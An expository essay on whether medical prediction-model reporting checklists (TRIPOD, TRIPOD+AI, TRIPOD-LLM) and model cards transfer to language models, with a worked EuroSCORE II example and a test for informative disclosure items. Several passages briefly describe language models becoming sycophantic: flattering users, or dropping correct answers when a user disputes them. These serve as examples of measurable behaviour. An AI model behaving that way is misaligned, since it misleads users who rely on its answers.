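# What prediction-model reporting standards can and cannot transfer to AI systems with learned behaviour

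## Reporting standards for prediction models and systems whose behaviour is learned

A prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses measured facts about a case to estimate an outcome or probability. Surgeons use such models to estimate a patient's risk of dying in an operation, and banks use them to estimate whether a borrower will repay. The people who rely on these estimates usually did not help build the model. For their benefit, a reporting standard lists what anyone who builds or tests a model must state, such as where the data came from, how many cases there were and what the finished formula is. Each entry on the list is called a disclosure item.

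Medicine has used lists of this kind for thirty years. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now publish documents that look much like the medical ones. Whether the same items serve the same purpose for language models depends on how prediction models and language models produce their outputs.

### From trial checklists to model cards

Medical reporting checklists began with clinical trials. Two initiatives in 1994 led to the publication in 1996 of CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the latest revision and opens by quoting the statistician Douglas Altman, who held that readers "should be told explicitly" what the researchers did and should not have to infer it.

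Prediction models got their own reporting checklist, TRIPOD, in 2015. Reviewers had been finding for years that published studies left out basic facts. In 39 reports on diabetes models, for example, researchers often poorly described key details of which predictors they had examined and how they had handled missing data. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) sets out TRIPOD's 22 numbered items, which divide into 37 entries. Collins and colleagues had regression mainly in mind, since nearly everyone used it at the time, and item 15a accordingly requires developers to present the whole model, including every regression coefficient. A reader who has the 37 answers can appraise the study, repeat it, and use the model on new patients.

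A completed checklist does not show that a model is good. The revised version for machine learning, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), says that it "is not a quality appraisal tool", and the 2015 statement has a similar warning. Researchers who built a poor model on too few patients can satisfy every item by reporting those flaws. A separate instrument, PROBAST, is designed for judging quality. Its current form, PROBAST+AI, has 34 questions, and *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* used it to rate the studies it reviewed.

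Machine-learning researchers took up the idea with the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every released model should come with a one- or two-page record in nine sections, from intended use to ethical considerations. They compared the card to TRIPOD. Their main concern was that a face-recognition system, for example, could look accurate on average and fail badly on darker-skinned women, so they wanted the card to break results down by group. They asked for less detail about how the model was made. They noted that the section on training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. The long reports that AI companies now publish with new models are still called model cards or system cards.

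### How a regression produces a probability

Logistic regression is the usual method in medicine for short-term outcomes such as death within 30 days. It multiplies each input by a fixed number, a coefficient, adds the results to a starting value called the intercept, and converts the sum into a probability. An invented model with two inputs might look like this:

z = −6 + 0.05 × age + 0.7 × smoker

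probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a 60-year-old smoker, z is −6 + 3 + 0.7 = −2.3, and the probability is about 9%. For a non-smoker of the same age, z is −3 and the probability is just under 5%.

The model has three parameters, and a reader can learn how each one affects the result without running the model. The 0.7 means that smoking doubles the odds (e^0.7 is about 2) for every patient. Because the model has no term for income, income can never change the result.

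Statisticians have two ways of checking whether the estimates are right. The first is discrimination, which is how well the model ranks cases that have the outcome above those that do not. Suppose two patients who died had estimated risks of 30% and 12%, and three who survived had 20%, 8% and 5%. Pairing each death with each survivor gives six pairs, and in five of them the patient who died had the higher estimate. That proportion, 0.83, is the area under the curve (AUC), the standard measure of discrimination. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

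Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10%, about 10 should have the event. Doubling all five estimates above would change the calibration but leave the ranking and the AUC the same. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a study of 2 million patients in the United Kingdom in which two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk had almost equal AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, the first would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74. The second overestimated risk and would have selected 206.

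External validation means testing a model on data from a setting other than the one in which it was built. Researchers developed one model for blocked coronary arteries on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, and others then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. According to Van Calster and colleagues, its AUC there was 0.69, and its estimates were too high overall and too extreme at both ends. Re-estimating the coefficients on the Innsbruck patients improved the calibration. An outside team can compute a model's predictions only if the original formula is disclosed, which is the practical reason for item 15a.

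### How a language model gets its behaviour

A large language model also computes probabilities, but for what comes next in a text. It takes the text so far, split into words and fragments of words, and uses many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every possible next fragment. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Refusals, flattering remarks and false claims all come from this loop, although none of them is written into the program.

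The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which a model's parameters, also called weights, get their values. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. This produces broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, people score the model's outputs, or automatic checks do so in subjects like mathematics, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If the people scoring like being agreed with, the model will tend to become agreeable, whether or not the developers intended it.

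The operator of an AI product usually gives the model a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The operator may also add filters, web access or other tools. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface and other components. A new system prompt can change how a product responds to users without changing the model's weights.

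Some developers publish all of a model's weights, but readers can't read them as they would a table of coefficients. There are billions of them, the same weight takes part in calculations about chemistry, grammar and the user's feelings, and its effect depends on the values of the others.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied how much can be learned from a single weight. They removed single weights, recorded on which texts the model's predictions changed, had another language model write a short description of those texts, and checked the description on new ones. In sparse models, where most weights are zero, 12 to 31% of the weights had one description that held up. The share was lower in ordinary dense models. Even a successful description covers only when a weight affects the model's predictions, not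 what the whole system will do with a nervous patient or a dishonest request.

Some weights are essential to a model's performance but do not specify any particular behaviour. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a handful of "super weights" to zero in a 7-billion-parameter model, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose about 4,400-fold. When they trained only the super weights of a smaller model, its score on a set of four-choice science questions fell from 61% to roughly 25%, the level of guessing. A standard fine-tuning method that makes small coordinated changes across whole layers raised the score from 61% to 67%. If training works through changes spread that widely, there is little hope of finding a new behaviour in a single weight.

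Model weights may become easier to interpret. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model into components and tied each to the information it reads or writes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a related method that works on real language models, but says it will probably need more development for larger ones. Both methods require researchers to do further computation to extract readable components, and neither yet gives an outsider a list of what the model will and won't do.

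### A test for disclosure items

A reporting item that worked well for a regression may be useless for a learned-behaviour system, meaning one whose behaviour comes from training and is not written down in readable form. An item is constraining if a truthful answer rules out some behaviours or lets an outsider check them. It is empty if the developers of two systems with opposite behaviour could truthfully give the same answer.

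One simple behaviour is whether a model stands by a correct answer or drops it when a user wrongly disputes it. The following two made-up items concern this behaviour.

Suppose a reporting standard includes the item "Describe how you trained the model to be honest." A developer whose model almost never drops a correct answer writes, "Human raters scored answers for honesty, and we trained the model to produce answers that score well." A competitor may have followed the same procedure with less careful raters and produced a model that drops correct answers nine times in ten. The competitor could truthfully submit the same sentence, so the item doesn't help readers tell the two models apart.

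Suppose a reporting item requires developers to take a given set of 200 questions that the model answers correctly, dispute each answer once, and report how often the model drops its answer, along with the wording and settings used. The first developer reports 12 out of 200 and the second reports 180. The item constrains what they can report, because neither could truthfully give the other's figure and anyone with access to the models can repeat the test.

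The verdict always concerns a particular behaviour. A result of 12 out of 200 is informative about whether the model stands firm on facts, but useless for predicting whether it will help with a fraud. The verdict also depends on the vaguest answer the item permits. A conscientious developer might answer the honesty item with the full instructions to raters and a thousand sample scores, and an outsider could learn a good deal from them, but the item does not require that detail.

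A reporting item about access should count as constraining because, if the answer is true, outsiders can test the model themselves. The item looks empty under the same-words rule, since two developers with opposite models can both write "anyone may query the model online", but anyone who queries the models will see the difference. Published weights also count, because anyone with enough computing power can run them, though few people can learn much from reading them. A published regression constrains more than either, because its coefficients rule out behaviours before anyone tests the model.

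All this assumes that somebody gives the answers and that they are true. Whether a false or missing answer has consequences is a separate question, and medicine's record on it is not encouraging. In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) examined 53 studies. Those using conventional statistics met 38% of the applicable TRIPOD items on average, and those using machine learning met 28% of the TRIPOD+AI items. The second figure is a little unfair, since many of the studies were published before TRIPOD+AI existed. But no study in either group fully reported how its sample size was chosen, an item that has been in TRIPOD since 2015.

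Journals can press authors to report more completely. Many require a completed checklist with each submission, according to the EQUATOR Network's *TRIPOD + AI statement* page. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. The difference may arise because better journals attract better authors, and Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that the review cannot prove that endorsement caused it.

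*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and Sena, 2019) reports a less favourable result from an experiment with the journal *PLOS ONE* on 1,689 manuscripts about animal research. Editors asked half of the authors, chosen at random, to complete a checklist showing where in the manuscript they had dealt with each item of ARRIVE, the reporting standard for that field. No paper in either group complied in full, and compliance improved on only one of 38 sub-items, animal husbandry, from 52% to 74%. Nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and manuscripts went on to the next stage even if their authors ignored the request twice.

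## EuroSCORE II: a risk equation published in full

EuroSCORE II estimates the risk that an adult will die after heart surgery. Surgeons use it when they explain an operation to a patient, and hospitals use it to judge whether more of their patients are dying than expected. It is a logistic regression with 18 risk factors. Its developers printed the whole equation in the paper that introduced it, three years before TRIPOD item 15a required this.

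Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012) built *EuroSCORE II* from the records of 22,381 patients who had operations at 154 hospitals in 43 countries during a twelve-week period in 2010. They fitted the model on about three quarters of these patients and tested it on the rest. The model predicts death in the hospital where the operation took place, so a patient who goes home and dies in the third week counts as a survivor. Many hospitals didn't know what had happened to patients after discharge, and data on survival at 90 days existed for only 44% of patients. In that group, including the later deaths raised mortality from 4.8% to 6.3%.

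### One patient by hand

The formula has more terms than the invented smoking example but turns z into a probability in the same way:

z = −5.324537 + the sum of (coefficient × value) over all risk factors

Most risk factors have the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. Age has the value 1 up to 60 and goes up by one for every year after that, so a 70-year-old has an age value of 11.

A 70-year-old woman, for example, is due to have one heart valve replaced in a planned operation. Moderate exertion leaves her short of breath, which is class II on the NYHA scale that cardiologists use. Her creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, is 70 ml per minute, which is a little low. She has no other risk factors.

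| Term | Contribution to z |
|---|---|
| Intercept | −5.325 |
| Age 70 (0.0285 × 11) | +0.314 |
| Female | +0.220 |
| NYHA class II | +0.107 |
| Creatinine clearance of 51 to 85 | +0.304 |
| One major procedure other than a bypass | +0.006 |
| Total | −4.374 |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^4.374), or 1.2%.

Now suppose she has had heart surgery before. The coefficient for previous heart surgery is 1.119, which raises z to −3.256 and the probability of death to 3.7%. Her odds of dying are about three times as high (e^1.119 is about 3.06).

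The predicted risk depends on definitions as well as coefficients. "Urgent", for example, means that the patient did not come in for a planned operation but cannot go home without one. Nashef and colleagues also printed the definitions. Without them, two hospitals could enter the same patient differently and get different risks from the same equation.

### What a reader can find without running a study

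Anyone with the paper can repeat this sum for any patient. They can also see which way each risk factor pushes the estimate and how hard, look for inputs where the answer is silly, try the equation on another hospital's records, and correct it if it turns out to be wrong there. They need neither the developers' permission nor a copy of their software. (Models built by machine learning usually have no simple equation to print, as Collins and colleagues point out in TRIPOD+AI.)

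Replacing a single valve adds a surprisingly small 0.006 to z, so the model gives it practically the same risk as a bypass operation. The paper also reports the coefficient's 95% confidence interval, which runs from −0.28 to 0.29, so the data don't show whether the true difference is positive or negative.

Readers can also see which risk factors the equation omits. Nashef and colleagues knew that liver failure makes heart surgery more dangerous, and tried to capture it with a blood test for albumin. They found almost no relationship between albumin and mortality, and suspected that hospitals had measured albumin in different units. The final equation has no liver term, so a patient's cirrhosis cannot change the score unless it affects another risk factor in the equation.

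Readers can also try extreme inputs. For an 89-year-old man having a planned bypass, with no other risk factors entered, the formula gives a risk of 1.1%. When Nashef presented the model at a 2011 conference, he warned surgeons that some of them would be "appalled" by this. The figure is so low because part of the effect of age is in the kidney term. The usual formula for creatinine clearance multiplies the patient's weight by 140 minus his age, so clearance falls as he gets older. If the man has the average weight and blood creatinine of the study's patients, his clearance is about 49, which counts as severe impairment, and his risk rises to 2.6%. Anyone who leaves the kidney field blank will therefore get a number that is much too low.

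The bands produce an odd jump in the estimate. A fall in clearance from 85 to 51 doesn't change it, but a further fall to 50 raises the predicted odds of death by 74%. The formula also has no upper age limit. It gives a man of 110, again with average weight and creatinine, a risk of 4.7% for a bypass. That figure is an extrapolation, because only 21 patients in the study were over 90 and the oldest was 95.

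### Testing it in other hospitals

Somebody has to count deaths to establish whether 1.2% is the right number for the woman with the valve, because this arithmetic cannot show that.

Nashef and colleagues were the first to test the model, on the 5,553 patients they had kept back. It predicted that 3.95% would die, and 4.18% did. The AUC was 0.81. But these patients came from the same hospitals and the same twelve weeks as those used to fit the model, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

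Sinha, Dimagli and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of mortality risk prediction models*, pooled 39 studies in which other teams had tested the equation on their own patients, 190,378 in total. The AUC was 0.78, close to the original. The ratio of observed to expected deaths, which is 1 when a model predicts the right total, was 1.12. But the 95% prediction interval for the ratio in a new setting ran from 0.43 to 2.91, so the number of deaths there could plausibly be less than half the prediction or almost three times as high. In the North American studies about half as many patients died as the model predicted, and in the South American ones more than twice as many. Sinha and colleagues rated more of the papers at high risk of bias than at low risk, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

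Silverborn, Nielsen and Karlsson (2023), in *The performance of EuroSCORE II in CABG patients*, examined all 14,118 first-time bypass operations done without other procedures in Sweden between 2012 and late 2017. EuroSCORE II had an AUC of 0.82, but the number of deaths was only 58% of the number it predicted.

EuroSCORE II made the opposite error at a hospital in Bogotá, 2,600 metres above sea level. Rodríguez-Lima, Garzón-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*, applied the 2012 paper's coefficients to 1,486 operations. The model predicted that 3.1% of the patients would die, but 7.9% did. The AUC was 0.74, lower than in Sweden. The researchers could not tell whether the excess deaths came from the altitude, sicker patients (81% of the operations were urgent), delays in reaching surgery or the care itself.

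The same team also tested a rival American score, the STS score, by submitting their cases in bulk to its official online calculator. The STS score ranked patients better than EuroSCORE II did. But testers depend on its owner to keep the calculator online and unchanged, whereas the EuroSCORE II equation, published in 2012, will remain available in libraries.

Accuracy also changes with time, and Collins and colleagues make the general point in TRIPOD+AI that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model." In *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, a study of 103,404 procedures, the ratio of observed to expected deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 across three-month periods, and the share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54%. By the time EuroSCORE II appeared, the first EuroSCORE had drifted so far that its logistic version predicted a mortality of 7.6% for the 2010 patients, when the actual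 figure was 3.9%. The developers now acknowledge on the EuroSCORE website that the second version also needs recalibration, and they are recruiting hospitals to supply data for a third.

### Correcting the predictions

When a regression ranks patients well but predicts too few deaths, the simplest fix is to raise only the intercept. Adding an amount a to the intercept adds a to every patient's z, which multiplies everyone's odds by e^a and leaves the AUC unchanged.

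For Bogotá, Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues estimated that the intercept needed to shift by 1.03, from −5.32 to −4.29, which multiplies every patient's predicted odds by 2.8. They also checked the spread of the predictions using the calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread is correct, below 1 when the predictions are too extreme and above 1 when they are not extreme enough. The slope was 1.04, so the error was almost entirely in the baseline.

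Nashef and colleagues recommend a cruder correction for advising patients. A hospital divides its actual deaths by its predicted deaths and multiplies each patient's risk by that ratio. In Bogotá the ratio is 2.5. The two methods can be compared on the woman with the valve (with and without earlier surgery), a patient at 20% risk, and the highest-risk patient in the Bogotá data.

| Original risk | Intercept raised by 1.03 | Risk multiplied by 2.5 |
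|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 3.7% | 9.7% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 41% | 50% |
| 52.8% | 76% | 132% |

The choice makes little difference for most patients, but for the last one the developers' own rule gives an impossible answer, which an outsider can discover with a calculator.

A correction that fits old data may not fit new data, so Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues used the 2019 to 2021 operations to estimate a shift, then tested it on later ones. The ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 2.97 to 1.33, a large improvement, though a third more patients still died than the corrected model predicted. Re-estimating every coefficient improved the predictions little further.

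Changing the intercept alone would not be enough in Sweden, where the ratio was 0.26 for patients under 60 and 0.90 for those 80 and over. An intercept low enough to give the right national total would still predict about twice as many deaths as occurred in the younger group, and too few in the older one. *Refitting EuroSCORE II for 120-day mortality after coronary artery bypass grafting* (Roefs, Sartipy and colleagues, 2026) used 45,016 Dutch operations to estimate a new intercept and a single multiplier for the old z, and added a term that lets the effect of age differ between men and women. On 16,374 Swedish operations, the new version had better calibration and discrimination than the original. The gain in discrimination must come from the added term, since a new intercept and a positive multiplier can't change how patients rank by predicted risk.

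Anyone can work out beforehand how any of these repairs will change each prediction, which is not true of updates to a language model.

### Causes and uses

The coefficients describe which patients died in 2010, and they can't be read as causal effects. The coefficient is 0.64 for patients on dialysis and 0.86 for patients with severely impaired kidneys who are not on dialysis. With all other factors equal, the predicted odds of dying are therefore about 20% lower for the patients on dialysis. This doesn't show that a surgeon could reduce a patient's odds of dying by starting dialysis before the operation, because people already settled on dialysis may differ from people with failing kidneys in many ways that nobody recorded. The study also included only 244 dialysis patients, and the confidence intervals for the two coefficients overlap widely.

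The size of a coefficient also depends on what else is in the model. Age had a coefficient of 0.049 when Nashef and colleagues considered it alone and 0.029 when the other factors were included. Because the risk factors overlap so much, several different equations fitted the data and gave similar predictions. Nashef and colleagues chose among these equations partly on "clinical face validity", meaning that the result had to look sensible to heart surgeons. Another team could reasonably have published different coefficients that predicted about as well.

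The equation also doesn't show how hospitals will use it. A doctor might quote the 1.2% to the woman with the valve as if it were a fact about her, although Nashef and colleagues warn that "No risk model predicts the outcome for an individual patient." According to Sinha and colleagues, guidelines on narrowed aortic valves use such scores to help choose between open surgery and replacing the valve through a catheter. A miscalibrated score could therefore change which operation a patient gets.

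Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues want hospitals like theirs to recalibrate EuroSCORE II before using it to advise patients or compare performance. Recalibrating is clearly right for advice, since a patient in Bogotá should be told the risk of surgery in Bogotá. It is more doubtful for comparing performance. If poor care causes some of the deaths above the predicted number, raising the intercept until predicted deaths match observed ones makes the hospital look average and hides the poor care.

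Hospitals can also make themselves look better by how they fill in the form. Recording two major procedures when there was only one adds 0.546 to z, which raises the woman's predicted risk from 1.2% to 2.1%. If she survives, the surgeon appears to have handled a harder case. Nashef conceded at the conference that "All models are subject to gaming". The published definitions help a little, because they list minor steps, such as closing the breastbone, that do not count as procedures. An auditor would still have to compare the form with the operating notes.

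## TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM: how the checklist was rewritten for machine learning

TRIPOD's item on presenting the full model suited EuroSCORE II because a logistic regression fits into a small table. Many machine-learning models are too large for such a table. A random forest, for example, combines the results of hundreds of decision trees, and printing them all would help a reader very little. In April 2019, researchers from the TRIPOD group announced that they would rewrite the checklist to cover such models.

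The new version, TRIPOD+AI, came out in April 2024 and replaced the old one, including for regression models. It has 27 main items, divided into 52 entries. Some are new, including those on fairness between patient groups and on sharing data and code. But Collins and colleagues had settled the list at a meeting in July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that they did not consider large language models.

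*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is a separate checklist of 19 main items with 50 subitems for medical studies that build, adapt or test a language model. Such a study may not involve prediction; its model might summarise discharge notes or answer patients' messages. Only 32 of the subitems therefore apply to every study, and the other 18 depend on the study's design and the model's task.

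### Three versions of the same items

| Subject | TRIPOD (2015) | TRIPOD+AI (2024) | TRIPOD-LLM (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15a: present the full model, with all coefficients and the intercept | 22: give details of the full model as a formula, code, object or programming interface, with any restrictions on access | No such item |
| Sample size | 8: explain how the study size was arrived at | 10: the same, separately for development and evaluation, and justify that the size was sufficient | No justification; 16d: numbers of patients and events, in evaluations that use patient data |
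| Confidence intervals | 16: performance measures with confidence intervals | 23a: the same, including key subgroups | 17: performance on the pre-specified metrics or in human evaluation, with no mention of intervals |
| Calibration | 10d: all performance measures used | 12e: the same, with calibration named as an example | 7a and 7c: metrics such as accuracy, relevance and consistency; calibration not named |
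| Development and evaluation data | 12 and 13c: differences in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors | 16 and 20c: much the same | 16c: comparison of important clinical variables, in some evaluations and "if available" |
| Updating | 10e and 17: describe any updating and its results | 12f and 24: the same, including updates for particular groups | 18: results of any updating, with the updated model's performance |

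In TRIPOD-LLM, Gallifant and colleagues kept the item on updating the model and weakened the requirement to compare data. They dropped the requirements to report the full model, justify the sample size and give confidence intervals, and they don't mention calibration. They mention statistical uncertainty only in the item on limitations.

Sample size and confidence intervals matter as much for a language model as for a regression. Suppose one developer disputes 20 of a model's correct answers and the model abandons one, while another disputes 200 and the model abandons ten. Both can report a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 24% for the small test and from about 3% to 9% for the large one. The small test therefore can't rule out a true rate of nearly one in four. Readers can calculate the interval themselves, but only if the paper reports the counts.

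There is a better excuse for leaving out calibration. When a model writes a letter to a patient, there is usually no predicted probability to compare with anything. However, Gallifant and colleagues include "outcome forecasting" among the tasks they cover, and their example is a study of whether language models can predict deaths among intensive-care patients. That is the same kind of job as EuroSCORE II's. A team could complete every TRIPOD-LLM entry for such a study without checking whether as many patients died as the model predicted, which is exactly where EuroSCORE II went wrong in Bogotá. (Nothing stops the team from filling in TRIPOD+AI as well.)

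A surgeon can compare one hospital's patients with the 22,381 in the EuroSCORE II dataset, but the text used to train a chatbot is too vast for a similar comparison. Item 5c of TRIPOD-LLM instead requires the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and in evaluation. When those dates are known, this is a sensible substitute for one purpose, which is ruling out memorised answers. If all the test questions are newer than the newest training text, the model can't have memorised the answers.

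### Reading, running and querying a model

Anyone who has a model's printed equation can read the coefficients to work out how the model makes a prediction for any patient, run the model privately on their own computers and records, and query it by entering a case. Item 15a therefore did not need to distinguish between these kinds of access.

Item 22 of TRIPOD+AI allows a model to be shared in forms that let people use it without necessarily showing them how it works. One is an "object", a file containing the fitted model that others can load and use. Another is an application programming interface, or API, which lets other people's software send cases to a model on the owner's computers and get the results back. Someone who has the file can run the model privately but may learn little by looking at it, while someone who has only an API can only query the model.

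The difference matters when a hospital wants to test the model. If it has the file, it can use records that must not leave the building, test as often as its computers allow, and keep the same version for ten years. If it has only an API, it depends on the owner, who can see the test cases, raise the price, add a filter, replace the model or shut it down. A hospital that gets different answers in March and in June may be unable to find out why.

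| Model | Read | Run privately | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published equation, such as EuroSCORE II | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random forest published as a file | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight language model | Hardly at all | Yes, with enough computing power | Yes |
| Closed model, fixed version behind an API | No | No | Yes, until the owner withdraws that version |
| Closed model behind a chat website | No | No | Yes, but the owner can change it at any time |

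Anyone with the hardware can test an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes all the weights, now or years later. But these tests cover only the bare model, and a company's chat product may behave differently because of its system prompt and filters.

Every option in item 22 counts as constraining because each lets outsiders test the model. But a test through an API is evidence only about the version the owner was serving that day. Some loosening of item 15a was unavoidable once models became too large to print on a page. Accepting an API went further than necessary, because developers can usually share a random forest as a file.

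TRIPOD-LLM does not require a study to make its model available, even through an API. TRIPOD+AI distinguishes in its footnotes between the code for a study's analysis (item 18f) and the code that runs the model on a new patient (item 22). TRIPOD-LLM kept an item for code that reproduces the study's results but has none for code that runs the model. A hospital that trains its own language model on patients' notes could therefore complete the whole checklist and never let an outsider use the model. It might have a good reason, such as the risk that the model will repeat parts of the notes, but no item requires it to give one. The omission makes no difference to a team that only tests somebody else's chatbot, since item 22 never applied to pure evaluations.

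### What TRIPOD-LLM adds

Most of the new items concern test conditions. Researchers must give the model's name, its version and the last date of its training. If the model is closed, they must also give the date they ran it. They must describe how they designed and chose their prompts, and report settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next piece of text. If people judged the outputs, they must report the judges' qualifications, the instructions the judges received and how closely the judges agreed.

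A version and a date tie a result to the system that produced it, but they don't describe how that system behaves. An outsider can check the claim that "the model dropped 12 of 200 correct answers" if it comes with a version, a date and the exact prompts. Without them, anyone who gets a different result can't tell whether the original claim was wrong or whether they tested something different.

The items closest to a language model's character are less informative. Item 6b requires developers to report their alignment strategy, such as reinforcement learning, and their alignment goals, for which the checklist suggests "helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness". Two companies could truthfully report the same strategy and goals even if one's model flatters users and the other's corrects them, so the item doesn't help readers tell these behaviours apart. Item 11 is more demanding. It requires developers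 who used such alignment methods to report the instructions, data and interface used for evaluation, and the characteristics of the evaluators. Publishing the full instructions would reveal a good deal, but a one-sentence summary also seems to satisfy the item. Neither item applies to a team that only tests an existing model.

### When developers have not released the information

Most medical researchers who study language models did not build them, and the companies that did may have published little about them. According to a note under the TRIPOD-LLM checklist, researchers who use an existing model should refer to whatever its developers have published, or else "state that this information is not available". Item 5a includes "unknown" among its examples of data sources, alongside web text and patient records.

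TRIPOD+AI (Collins et al.) already allowed something similar. It tells researchers to say so if the information for an item is unknown or irrelevant. But researchers who study a prediction model have usually built it or have the paper by those who did. With a closed language model, the researchers filling in the checklist lack information held by the company, which does not complete the checklist itself.

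*AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) includes a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist for a study in which a team applied general-purpose models to a hospital's records. The team marked the entry on building steps, such as fine-tuning, as not applicable because it had only prompted the models, which the checklist permits. Its abbreviated version of item 6a covers the name, version and dates of use but omits the last date of training, which the official item requires. The omission may just be a slip in abbreviating, but the training date is the one detail of these that has to come from the developer.

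The note is easy to defend because researchers can't disclose what they haven't been told. If the checklist required it, they would have to guess or stop studying the models that patients and doctors use. Readers also learn something from "not available". If the training data are unknown, for instance, readers know that the test questions may have been among them. If the paper omitted the item, readers couldn't tell whether the authors had forgotten it.

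Even so, the note greatly limits what the checklist can guarantee. An item constrains a report only as much as the vaguest answer it permits, and researchers using a closed model can now answer "not available" to any item about its development. Reports on two models with opposite behaviour can therefore have identical answers to all of those items. Only the items about the researchers' own test still constrain the report.

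TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM both present their checklists as minimum requirements. Gallifant and colleagues argue that complete reports help readers judge a study's methods, reduce overinterpretation and make the work easier to repeat. According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), a checklist can also help researchers at the design stage, when they can still decide to save their prompts. Modest requirements are also easier to meet. If TRIPOD-LLM required access to the weights, almost no study of ChatGPT could comply, and journals would probably ignore the rule.

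Gallifant and colleagues also wanted to work quickly. TRIPOD+AI took five years and two rounds of surveys, with 170 and then 200 respondents, and language models had developed beyond what it covered before it was published. TRIPOD-LLM went from registration to a public preprint in twelve weeks in 2024. It is intended as a living document, with a panel that is to meet every three months to consider comments and new research. The panel can reword, merge, split or retire items, and the current version is kept on a website. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that the faster process may have limited the breadth of advice they received, and that the printed checklist will probably go out of date. This seems a reasonable compromise for language models, but a statement that a study followed TRIPOD-LLM will tell readers little unless it specifies the version.

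### Which items researchers fill in

In the largest of these adherence reviews of clinical prediction models, *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022) checked 152 papers from 2018 and 2019 against the 2015 checklist. They drew the papers from random samples of almost 25,000 search results, and two reviewers extracted the data from each one. The median paper met 38.7% of the applicable items, and the best met 65%. Authors reported following TRIPOD in only five papers.

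Which items were missing matters more than the average. Of the 152 papers, 98% described the source of the data and 95% discussed limitations, but only 6 of the 116 papers to which the item applied presented the full model. Most papers (70%) reported discrimination, or how well a model ranks patients, but only 12.5% reported calibration, or whether its probabilities are right.

In their covid-19 review, Partheniadis and colleagues applied TRIPOD to 31 studies that used conventional statistics and TRIPOD+AI to 22 that used machine learning, which allows a comparison between the two checklists.

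| Item | Andaur Navarro and colleagues: machine learning, TRIPOD | Partheniadis and colleagues: conventional, TRIPOD | Partheniadis and colleagues: machine learning, TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | 98% | 90% | 23% |
| Limitations | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Missing data | 29% | 35% | 9% |
| Sample size | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Performance results | 6% | 16% | 0% |
| Full model | 5% | 13% | 5% |

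Broadly, authors reported the items they could cover with a paragraph of general prose and left out those that would have let someone check their work. Titles and abstracts were exceptions. They have little to do with checking, yet only seven of the 152 papers had a complete title and none had a complete abstract. Both items have many parts, and a paper had to include every part to pass.

The source of data may be the most revealing line in the table. The 2015 wording required only a description of where the data came from, and the pass rate was 98%. TRIPOD+AI also requires the reasons for using those data and an account of how representative they are, and the pass rate among the covid-19 studies was 23%. The two sets of papers cover different subjects, so the wording can't explain the whole gap, but it suggests that the 98% reflects how little the old item required.

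The low figures for the full model may be partly due to an item written for regression coefficients, which Andaur Navarro and colleagues say needs updating for machine learning. But only 20% of their papers explained how to use the model on a new patient, which an online calculator would have done. Item 22 of TRIPOD+AI accepts code, a file or an API, but only one of the 22 covid-19 studies met it. Those studies all came out before TRIPOD+AI, so the researchers weren't ignoring the item, but the other 21 studies didn't include in any complete form what it would later require. Partheniadis and colleagues also report that 42% of all the studies made their final model available, so many must have failed the item on some detail.

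Machine learning is not especially to blame for poor reporting. Andaur Navarro and colleagues cite an earlier review of 146 studies that excluded machine learning and found overall adherence of 44%. They also cite a comparison of regression studies in seven leading medical journals, where adherence was 74% before TRIPOD and 76% after it. The journal seems to have mattered much more than the checklist.

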